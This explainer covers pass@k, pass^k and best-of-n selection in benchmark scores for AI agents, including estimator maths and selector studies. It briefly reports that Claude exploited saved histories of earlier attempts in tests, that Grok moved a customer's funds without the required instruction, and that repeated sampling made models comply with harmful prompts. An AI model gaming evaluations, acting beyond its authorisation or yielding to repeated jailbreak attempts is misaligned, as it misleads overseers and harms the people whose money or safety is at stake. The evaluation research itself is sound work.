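# Pass@k, best-of-n selection and repeated attempts in AI agents' reported success rates

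## What is an agent's success rate, and where do repeated attempts enter it?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or filling in forms, and reading the results to decide what to do next. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way of checking each result, and publish the share of tasks solved as the agent's success rate. An agent rarely acts the same way every time it tries a task, so the published rate depends on how many attempts it had at each task and on whether the evaluators averaged those attempts, kept the best one or required all of them to succeed.

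### Agents, scaffolds and graders

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 deployed products and used four working criteria. A product qualified if it could work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change its surroundings through tools, and handle vague instructions and new tasks.

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools, and the code that combines them with the model, "scaffolding". Other writers say "scaffold" or "harness". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an agent evaluation tests "the harness and the model working together". A success rate quoted for the model alone is therefore incomplete. Bjarnason,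 Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran one coding model, Devstral-2, in two scaffolds on the same 500 tasks, and it solved an average of 63.5% in the first and 34.9% in the second.

Those 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Each task is an issue reported in a public software project, and the agent has to change the project's code to resolve it. The project's test suite serves as the grader, and an attempt succeeds if the change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before.

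Other kinds of work need more elaborate graders. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) built 50 tasks set in two simulated banks and graded them with automatic checks on the recorded transactions and judgments by a language model. One task is to divide assets among three business partners. In two attempts, the agent paid out the correct total of $40,000 in cash, but in one of them it gave the first partner $165 too much and the other two too little. The grader failed that attempt because it checked each partner's payment, while a check on the total alone would have passed both attempts.

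Graders can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected a number with more decimal places. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold.

Some benchmarks award partial credit, which can change how agents rank. On the Bank-World tasks that involve a conversation with a bank employee, Gemini 4 Argon earned more partial credit than GPT-6.1 Sol (an average of 0.51 against 0.44) but fully completed fewer attempts (36.5% against 42.5%). Pass@k and related metrics count only full successes.

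### Why two attempts at one task can end differently

An attempt is one complete run of an agent on a task from a fresh start. Researchers also call it a trial, a run, a sample or a rollout. An agent that runs some tests, sees them fail and rewrites its code is still on its first attempt. The fresh start matters because what earlier runs leave behind can help or hurt the agent. In some internal tests at Anthropic, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of previous attempts.

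Attempts can diverge even when they start identically. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything written so far, so a small difference caused by sampling or hardware arithmetic can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites, where an agent had to let programmers loop directly over a set of numbered pages. The researchers set the model's sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes randomness. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then phrased the next sentence slightly differently. In one run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and it later inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory, explored more widely and solved the task.

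Attempts can also differ because the agent judges differently what it may do. In one Bank-World task, the agent has $10,105.91 left over from the sale of a truck. The customer wants to keep some of it for payroll and put the rest towards a credit line, but has not said how much. The task requires the customer's instruction before any money moves. In one attempt, Grok 4.7 asked for the amount, was told $6,000 and divided the money accordingly. In another, it noted that nobody had given an amount, moved the entire sum into the customer's operating account and offered to change this later. Grok completed the whole task in four of eight attempts.

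### The per-task success probability

If an agent could repeat one task a very large number of times, the share of successful attempts would settle at some value. That value is the per-task success probability, p. It belongs to one agent and one task, and it can vary enormously across a benchmark. Rupawalla gave models from four competing developers eight attempts at each of 25 conversational tasks and counted how often each task ended in full success:

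| Model | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved 1 to 7 times | Tasks solved all 8 times | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 16 | 2 | 44.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 9 | 5 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 | 18 | 1 | 36.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 36.5% |

Sol and Grok are only six points apart in the last column, but the other columns show that they perform quite differently. Sol solves most tasks either every time or never, while Grok solves nearly every task sometimes and none every time. They also differ in which tasks they solve most often. Sol solved a task about holding funds and verifying a beneficiary in all eight attempts, and Grok never solved it. On another task, Grok succeeded in six of eight attempts and Sol in none.

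Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If one agent always solves only the same half of its tasks, and another has an even chance on every task, both score 50%. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second agent's failures have no such pattern to learn.

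Evaluators can only estimate p from a handful of attempts. A task with a 10% chance of success will still produce eight failures in a row about 43% of the time if the attempts do not influence one another, so a task marked "never solved" in the table may still be solvable. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. It is sensible to suspect the task first, but the agent can also be at fault. All four models failed one Bank-World task in all 32 attempts, and the failure Rupawalla traced was a real mistake by the agent, which had looked up how much the customer had already borrowed and then left it out of the calculation.

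### Four uses of several attempts

The simplest way to use repeated attempts is to average them. Pass@1 is the average chance of success on a single attempt, over all tasks. Extra attempts make the estimate steadier without changing what it measures. Evaluators can compute it from one attempt per task, and according to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers do. Only the grader has to determine which attempts succeeded, and it can do so after they are finished.

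Pass@k, which some researchers call coverage, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It never falls as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that how fast it rises depends on how single-attempt success probabilities (p) are distributed across the benchmark's tasks, especially near zero.

Here too, the grader picks out the correct attempts, but a user must do so without it to benefit from the k attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) begins its analysis of pass@k by assuming a perfect verifier, one that always recognises a correct answer. A programmer with thorough tests may come close to having one, but most people who give work to an agent do not. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) therefore reserve pass@k for work such as code generation or brainstorming,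 where a person can look through several outputs and take the best.

A product that has to deliver one answer can use best-of-n, in which the agent makes n attempts and a selector submits the one it ranks highest. The selector may be a vote among the answers, a set of tests, a scoring model or a person. It has to choose without access to the grader, which receives only the submitted answer. A best-of-n score therefore depends on both the agent and the selector.

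Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, again averaged over tasks. One failed attempt is enough to fail the task, so nobody needs to pick out the right attempt. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of four tasks. It succeeds five times on task A, four times on task B, once on task C and never on task D. The table gives the results for one attempt and for three.

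| Task | Successes in 5 attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| C | 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 65% | 35% |

There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts. Six of them include task C's one success, which gives 60%, and four leave out task B's one failure, which gives 40%. Tasks A and D score the same in every column, so the gap between 35% and 65% comes entirely from tasks B and C, where the agent is inconsistent.

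Suppose a selector chooses one of three attempts to submit. If it picks at random, the agent scores 50%, the same as with a single attempt, and the other two attempts waste computing power. A perfect selector submits a success whenever there is one and scores 65%. No selector can score higher, because on the remaining draws all three attempts fail. A selector that submitted a failure whenever one was available would score 35%, which is worse than picking at random.

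Real agents' scores spread out in the same way, and more widely. On the conversational tasks in Bank-World, Opus has the highest pass@1, at 44%. Grok has the highest pass@8, having solved 88% of the tasks at least once. Sol has the highest pass^8, having solved 20% of the tasks every time, while Grok solved none of them every time. So three of the four models each rank first on one of these measures, all calculated from the same records. Rupawalla treats the differences in the averages as inconclusive, which is fair with only 25 tasks, and Grok also played the bank employee in every conversation, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The spread also appears on a larger benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview, and measured a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

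Which of these figures matters depends on what happens to the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, with a customer-service agent whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful in the first role and unacceptable in the second. El Filali and Bedar call pass^k the true measure of readiness for agents that work with no human in the loop. That is not obvious, because a person who hands over a job once gets one attempt at it, while pass^k describes several attempts at the same job. But pass@1 is an average over a benchmark's tasks, and this person has only one task, whose success probability p nobody has measured. It is therefore unclear which number describes an agent that gets one try with nobody checking the result.

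## What does pass@k measure, and how is it calculated?

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It comes from research on code generation, where a computer can test a candidate program in seconds. Researchers have since applied it to mathematics, attacks on AI safeguards, and agents that take many steps on a task.

### From program search to HumanEval

Before 2019, researchers mostly scored longer generated programs by how closely the text matched a reference program, so a correct program written in another way lost marks. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) scored programs by running them. They collected 18,356 short C++ programs submitted to easy programming-contest problems and paid crowdworkers to describe each line in plain words. Their system had to turn the descriptions back into a working program. It proposed up to 100 translations of each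 line, tried the combinations in order of probability, and stopped when a program passed the public tests. It then submitted only that program, which also had to pass hidden tests.

Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of programs the system may compile and test. At B = 100, their best method solved 44.7% of the examples, compared with about 25% for the most probable translation alone. The measure differs from today's pass@k because the trials were successive steps of one search and the system chose its own submission using the public tests.

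Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited the idea to Kulal's group and used the name pass@k for it. They were presenting Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub, and needed problems whose solutions were not already in that training data. They wrote 164 by hand and called the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model's code counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests, which average 7.7 per problem.

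With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems. With 100 samples, it solved 70.2% according to the paper's summary, or 72.3% according to its main table. Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% with 100.

Chen and colleagues justified the larger number by comparing it with how people program. Programmers write code, run it and fix it, and drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly imitates this. The metric also suited short functions because each sample cost very little and was a separate draw from the model, and tests could judge all the samples automatically. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the metric suits agents less well. One run may involve dozens of tool calls, take a lot of time and money, and leave changes that evaluators have to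 undo before the next run. Engineers who give such an agent a job also do not run it fifty times and keep the best result.

In the Codex experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's outputs vary, rises with k. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each sample somewhat less accurate but makes it more likely that at least one of the hundred is right. Reported pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different temperatures, and a user running the model at one temperature may not reproduce both.

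### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded. The result is correct on average but noisy, because a hundred attempts yield only a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues make n attempts, where n is at least k (they used 200), and count the successes, c. They then ask what share of all possible groups of k attempts would have contained a success:

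pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the failures alone, and it is zero if there are fewer than k failures. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed.

In the four-task example from the previous section, the agent made five attempts at each task, so each task has C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups of three attempts.

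| Task | Successes (c) | Groups with only failures, C(5 − c, 3) | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Average | | | 65% |

The same twenty attempts also give a pass@2 of 60%, a pass@4 of 70% and a pass@5 of 75%. They cannot give a pass@10, because there are only five attempts per task. Any figure for a k larger than n relies on assumptions about how the agent would have performed on further attempts.

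The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any k of the n attempts are themselves k fresh attempts, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the per-task success probability. That holds for every group, and averaging over the groups leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing algebraically. The number of successes, i, follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the fraction is

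Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

with the sum running from i = 0 to n − k. The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i), which turns the expression into

(1 − p)^k · Σ C(n − k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − k − i)

The remaining terms are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so they sum to 1, which leaves (1 − p)^k.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

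A simpler but biased estimate skips the counting and puts the observed success rate into the formula for k independent attempts, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For task C this plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8^3, or 48.8%, compared with 60% from the unbiased estimator.

The two calculations differ in whether the same failed attempt can be counted more than once. Drawing three of task C's five attempts without putting any back gives three failures with probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40%. The plug-in formula is equivalent to putting each attempt back before the next draw, which gives a probability of 4/5 × 4/5 × 4/5 = 51.2%.

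One task cannot show which method is right, because nobody knows the task's true p. Suppose that p is exactly 20%, so the true pass@3 is 48.8%, and that evaluators repeat the five-attempt experiment many times.

| Successes in 5 attempts | How often this happens | Plug-in estimate of pass@3 | Unbiased estimate of pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 60% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 78.4% | 90% |
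| 3 | 5.1% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 41.5% | 48.8% |

With exactly one success, the plug-in estimate happens to be correct and the unbiased estimate is too high. The unbiased estimate has to be too high here to offset the third of experiments that record no success, for which both methods return zero. The plug-in estimate doesn't offset those zeros, so it is too low on average. This happens because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

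Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. Because the bias shrinks as n grows, an evaluator who uses the plug-in formula can raise a model's score just by collecting more samples. Two models' plug-in scores are therefore not comparable if they come from different numbers of samples.

### Why the spread across tasks matters

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its per-task values, and extra attempts raise some of those values much more than others. Chen and colleagues give three examples from HumanEval. Codex had a 90% chance of writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance with one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance with one that decodes text whose characters had been cycled in groups of three. Ten attempts would raise these chances to practically 100%, 84% and 5%. A hundred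 attempts would raise the last one only to 39%.

Agents with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@10 scores. In the previous section's example, two agents both have a pass@1 of 50%. One always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is also 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so it fails a task only if all ten attempts fail, and its pass@10 is 99.9%.

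Readers therefore can't calculate pass@10 from a published pass@1 alone. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass@1 is 35%. Putting 35% into the formula for ten attempts gives 98.7%, but averaging pass@10 across the tasks gives 91.9%.

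The error can be far larger on a real benchmark. If Codex had a 28.8% chance of solving each HumanEval problem on every attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts, but Chen and colleagues measured 46.8%. The spread in success rates across problems can also reverse a ranking, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 on the Bank-World tasks.

### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Some weak models did much better with more attempts. Gemma-2B's success rate on competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, and Pythia-160M's on maths problems rose from 0.27% to 57%. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

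In one of their experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct worked as an agent in an open-source scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each issue requires changing only one file. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250.

Brown and colleagues point out that 56% exceeded the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. This compares a pass@250 with a pass@1, and the benchmark's own tests identified which of the 250 attempts succeeded. Their cost comparison has the same limitation: five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. A programmer with a new bug saves that money only if she can tell which of the five fixes works.

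### Why average failure falls as a power law

Coverage in these experiments often rose along a regular curve, which Brown and colleagues modelled with a power law. Under this model, after most tasks have been solved at least once, each doubling of the number of attempts solves about the same fraction of the remaining tasks.

That is strange, because the chance of failing any single task falls much faster. Each attempt multiplies the chance of having no success by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. If p is 20%, it is 11% after ten attempts and 1.2% after twenty, since doubling the attempts squares it.

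*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* resolves the puzzle. It uses data from Pythia models' attempts at 128 maths problems and from repeated attempts to make several well-known AI systems comply with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the decline was exponential, as expected. The power law appeared only in the average across tasks, and it came from tasks with very small success probabilities.

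Suppose the probability p that an agent solves a task in one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's tasks. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). On average, 10% of tasks remain unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. After k attempts, the agent has almost certainly solved every task with p well above 1/k, and most of the unsolved tasks have p around 1/k or lower. The share of tasks with such low p shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, even though each task's own chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k.

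In general, average failure provably falls as k^−b for large k if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). The even spread corresponds to b = 1. If more tasks have p near zero, b is smaller and failure falls more slowly. At b = 0.5, for example, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts. The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a failure curve that fell faster than any power law. The model complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of near-impossible prompts.

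A few attempts per task give little information about pass@k when k is large. The score then depends on tasks that the agent solves once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, and in a small sample these look the same as tasks it can never solve.

### Independent attempts and a reliable grader

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent and start afresh. Brown and colleagues kept each attempt fully isolated. If an agent can read what its earlier attempts left behind, a group of k attempts sampled from the recorded attempts no longer represents k new ones. An outage that ruins several attempts at once has a similar effect.

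Jiang and colleagues describe a cruder violation, in which evaluators set n to the number of unit tests for one submission and c to the number that pass. An agent whose only submission passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one whose only submission passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither has solved its task. Their demonstration uses synthetic submissions, so it shows how large the error can be but not how common it is.

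The calculations also assume that the grading is accurate. Occasional errors in the agent's favour hardly affect pass@1, but they accumulate over many attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of attempts at a task that the agent cannot do, the task has an 87% chance of counting as solved after 100 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. Some solutions used an unordered collection without fixing the order, and passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. Removing the problems with unreliable tests left the results similar, so these faults do not explain the rise to 56%.

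An error in the grader can also make a task impossible to pass. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B 10,000 attempts at each of a set of school maths problems. It failed every attempt on only one problem, and the official answer to that problem was wrong.

Guessing inflates pass@k even when the grader works perfectly. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. The chance of being wrong ten times in a row is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so random guessing scores 94% at pass@10. On yes-or-no questions it scores 99.9%. Pass@k therefore means little on tasks with few possible answers, unless the agent's score is compared with the score from guessing at the same k. Guessing is much less likely to produce code that passes a set of tests.

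Maths problems with a short final answer fall in between. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that their models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The model they started from had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. On a harder competition set, it was 5 out of 6, excluding one unclear case. Most of these successes were evidently not due to luck, although the check covered few problems.

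### Pass@k as a measure of what a model can reach

Yue and colleagues make the clearest case for using pass@k at large k. An average over attempts can make a model look incapable of solving a problem that it solves occasionally. They use pass@k to learn which problems a model can potentially solve, not to measure its practical usefulness. A solution that appears once in 200 attempts can still be valuable if a search procedure can find it or training can make it more common.

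The argument needs a limit on k because, as Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues answer that their models produced correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which researchers can feasibly run. Whether a problem is "within reach" of a model therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

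For agents, the permitted length of an attempt also matters. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define a version of pass@k that limits both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use in each. In their example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find out who directed the film before it can search for that person's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, an agent that would succeed with two may look incapable no matter how many attempts it gets.

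### Does training turn pass@k into pass@1?

Developers now train many models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this worked perfectly, a model's pass@k before training would predict its pass@1 afterwards.

Yue and colleagues compared models on maths, coding and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

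Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 2% chance of solving another. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@100 is 93%. If training raises the first chance to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@100 falls to 50%.

Later work reports the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, though these are small changes in one model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary RLVR has trouble going further because training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails.

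Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a ceiling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some the model could not initially solve in 256 attempts became solvable. The overall pass@256 concealed these gains because other problems became unsolvable in the meantime. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a proof that the curves must cross when training takes probability away from a dense range of hard problems that the original model could occasionally solve, and need not cross otherwise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that studies in this debate have mostly compared single estimates of pass@k without testing whether the difference between the whole curves is larger than chance would explain.

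Training does not even convert all of a model's existing ability into first-attempt success. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' pass@1 remained far below the original models' pass@256 for all six training algorithms they tried. A high pass@k is therefore evidence that a model has some ability that training or search can build on, but it poorly predicts how often a trained model will succeed at the first attempt.

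Zhai and colleagues report the opposite pattern for agents that search for information. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that need two dependent searches. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions, the trained agent solved 81 at least once and the original model solved 77. Their scores with very few attempts were almost the same. The researchers conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

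The evidence for that is thin. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and six fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, the same two models each solved three questions that the other did not. An agent that solves a question in 1% of attempts will also fail 64 times in a row more than half the time, so the original agent may already have been able to solve some of the five "new" questions.

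## How do systems choose one answer from many parallel attempts?

*Multi-Agent Verification* traces best-of-n to work from 2020 and 2021, in which a scoring model rated several texts from a language model and the system kept the highest-rated one. Coding agents now use many other methods to choose an answer.

### From n attempts to one submission

Suppose an agent has to fix a reported bug and may make five attempts. The system makes five copies of the project and runs one attempt in each, so no attempt changes files another is using. (This doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment.) Because the attempts run in parallel, they take about as long as the slowest one.

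The system then drops attempts that crashed, changed nothing or broke code that used to work. The selector ranks the rest, and the system submits the top-ranked attempt. The system also needs a rule for when the selector fails to choose.

The rule for what to submit when a model fails to choose can decide whether extra attempts help at all. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models 100 programming problems each. With one attempt per problem, the models solved 419 of the 500 cases. When each model instead wrote three programs and then named the one to submit, the number of correct submissions fell to 376, partly because a model sometimes returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have made 61 more submissions correct at no extra cost, for a total of 437, which is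 18 more than with one attempt.

### Votes, tests, scores and comparisons

The selector that needs the least computation reuses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token as it writes. In the Codex experiments of 2021, Chen and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each program and submitted the program with the highest average. (A sum would favour short programs.) With 100 samples per problem, Codex-S solved 44.5% of HumanEval this way, up from 37.7% with one sample but far below its pass@100 of 77.5%. The selector captured about a sixth of the possible gain. A program with a higher average is somewhat more likely to be correct, but the link is weak.

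A majority vote submits the most common answer among the attempts. It suits maths problems, where answers are numbers that can be compared exactly. If 30% of attempts at a problem are right and the wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers, a vote over many attempts will almost always submit the right answer. But if 30% are still right and 40% make the same mistake, the vote will almost always submit that mistake, and the chance of success on that problem falls from 30% for a single attempt to nearly zero. Voting also needs at least three attempts. With two, as Yang and colleagues note, a disagreement is a tie, so the vote cannot improve on the first answer.

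Voting works less well for code because two correct fixes rarely look identical. Agentless, a system that repairs software in a fixed sequence of steps, partly solves this problem. According to *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), it converts each patch into a standard form that ignores comments and spacing, then submits the most frequent one. Fixes that solve the bug in different ways still count as different answers.

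Agentless also runs the project's regression tests, the existing tests that check whether old features still work. A patch that breaks them is probably wrong, so they help filter out bad patches. But a patch that changes nothing would pass them all, so a separate check is needed to show whether the reported bug is fixed.

To check whether a patch fixes a bug, the agent can write its own test. A good test reproduces the bug on the original code but not after a correct fix. When Ma and colleagues prepared training data, they could confirm this by running each test against the developers' real fix. An agent working on a new bug has no such fix. If it misunderstands the issue, its test and its patch may contain the same mistake, and the incorrect patch will pass.

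A trained scoring model, often called a critic or reward model, learns from past attempts that have already been graded. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes one for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The team labelled the last step of each training attempt 1 if the finished code passed all the tests and 0 if it did not. Each earlier step received 0.99 times the value of the step after it, so an action taken 50 steps before a successful ending got a label of about 0.61. The team then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict these values. On the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 60.6% with one attempt and 66.4%, or 29 more issues, when the critic chose among five.

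A system can also use another model run to compare the candidates. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model judge attempts against separate criteria, repeat its judgments and give finely graded scores. The developers of the model Nemotron 3.5 Super adopted this method (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). For command-line tasks, the same model that made the attempts also judges them. It reads the task and the records of two attempts, then compares how well they follow the instructions, whether the output matches what the task asked for, and whether there are signs of errors.

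A simple test can choose between attempts better than a model can. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's choice among the programs from their experiment with a rule that submits whichever program passes the most examples printed in the problem. The rule gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 437 for the model's choice after correcting for missing choices. It used no model tokens, and leaving out the judging stage lowered the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. On maths problems, which come with no examples to run, the model's judgment did slightly better than a three-way vote (186 correct against 182, out of 292) but cost more.

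### How much of pass@n survives the selection

An attempt can only be correct if it is among the candidates, so a best-of-n score splits into two factors:

best-of-n score = pass@n × the chance that the selector picks a correct attempt when there is one

A system's success rate equals the share of tasks its agent solves in at least one attempt, multiplied by the share of those tasks for which its selector picks a correct attempt. Yang and colleagues call the second factor conversion. The identity is elementary accounting, as they say, but it shows whether a system fails tasks because its agent never solves them or because its selector doesn't pick the correct attempt.

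Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, applied this idea to SWE-bench Verified. Their system, also called CodeMonkeys, finds the relevant files, generates candidates and selects one. To find the files, a small model reads every Python file in the project except the tests and marks the relevant ones, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet then ranks by importance. Claude next makes ten attempts at each issue. In each attempt, it writes an edit to the code and a script to test it, and can revise each up to eight times after seeing the results of running them.

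To select an answer, the system first runs the scripts from all the attempts against the candidate edits and keeps the three edits that pass the most scripts. A final model run then writes new tests to tell these three apart and chooses one based on the results.

At least one of the ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the 500 issues, and the submitted edit was correct for 57.4%. The system therefore submitted a correct edit for 82% of the issues where it had one (57.4/69.8). For the other 62 of those issues, it submitted a wrong edit.

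The *CodeMonkeys* project page gives the score as 57.7%, but the paper and the results table that the Scaling Intelligence Lab published with the system give 57.4%. The total of 500 issues supports the lower figure, because 287 issues is 57.4% of the total and no whole number of issues gives 57.7%.

CodeMonkeys' conversion of 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because many issues have several correct edits among the ten, and any selector will do well on those. Picking an edit at random would have scored 45.8%, a conversion of 66%. It is more useful to compare a selector with both random and perfect choice, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) includes both as reference points. CodeMonkeys gained 11.6 of the 24 percentage points between random and perfect choice, or about half.

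Adding more varied candidates raised the highest achievable score but didn't make selection easier. Ehrlich and colleagues combined their edits with the submissions of four other leading systems. At least one candidate was correct for 80.8% of issues, and their selector scored 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the five systems alone. The selector still chose a correct candidate for 82% of the issues that had one, so both its score and the number of issues where it missed a correct candidate rose.

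### Selectors for agents in 2026

The choice of selector can matter more than the number of attempts. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Three scoring models then each chose among the same eight attempts. Two of them raised the score to 59.4% and 59.6%, and the third, which the researchers built themselves, raised it to 68.2%. Their model predicts a detailed test report for each attempt and uses it to judge the attempt, while the other two score each attempt directly. With one of those two, the score stopped improving after about five attempts, and with the other, it fluctuated after three.

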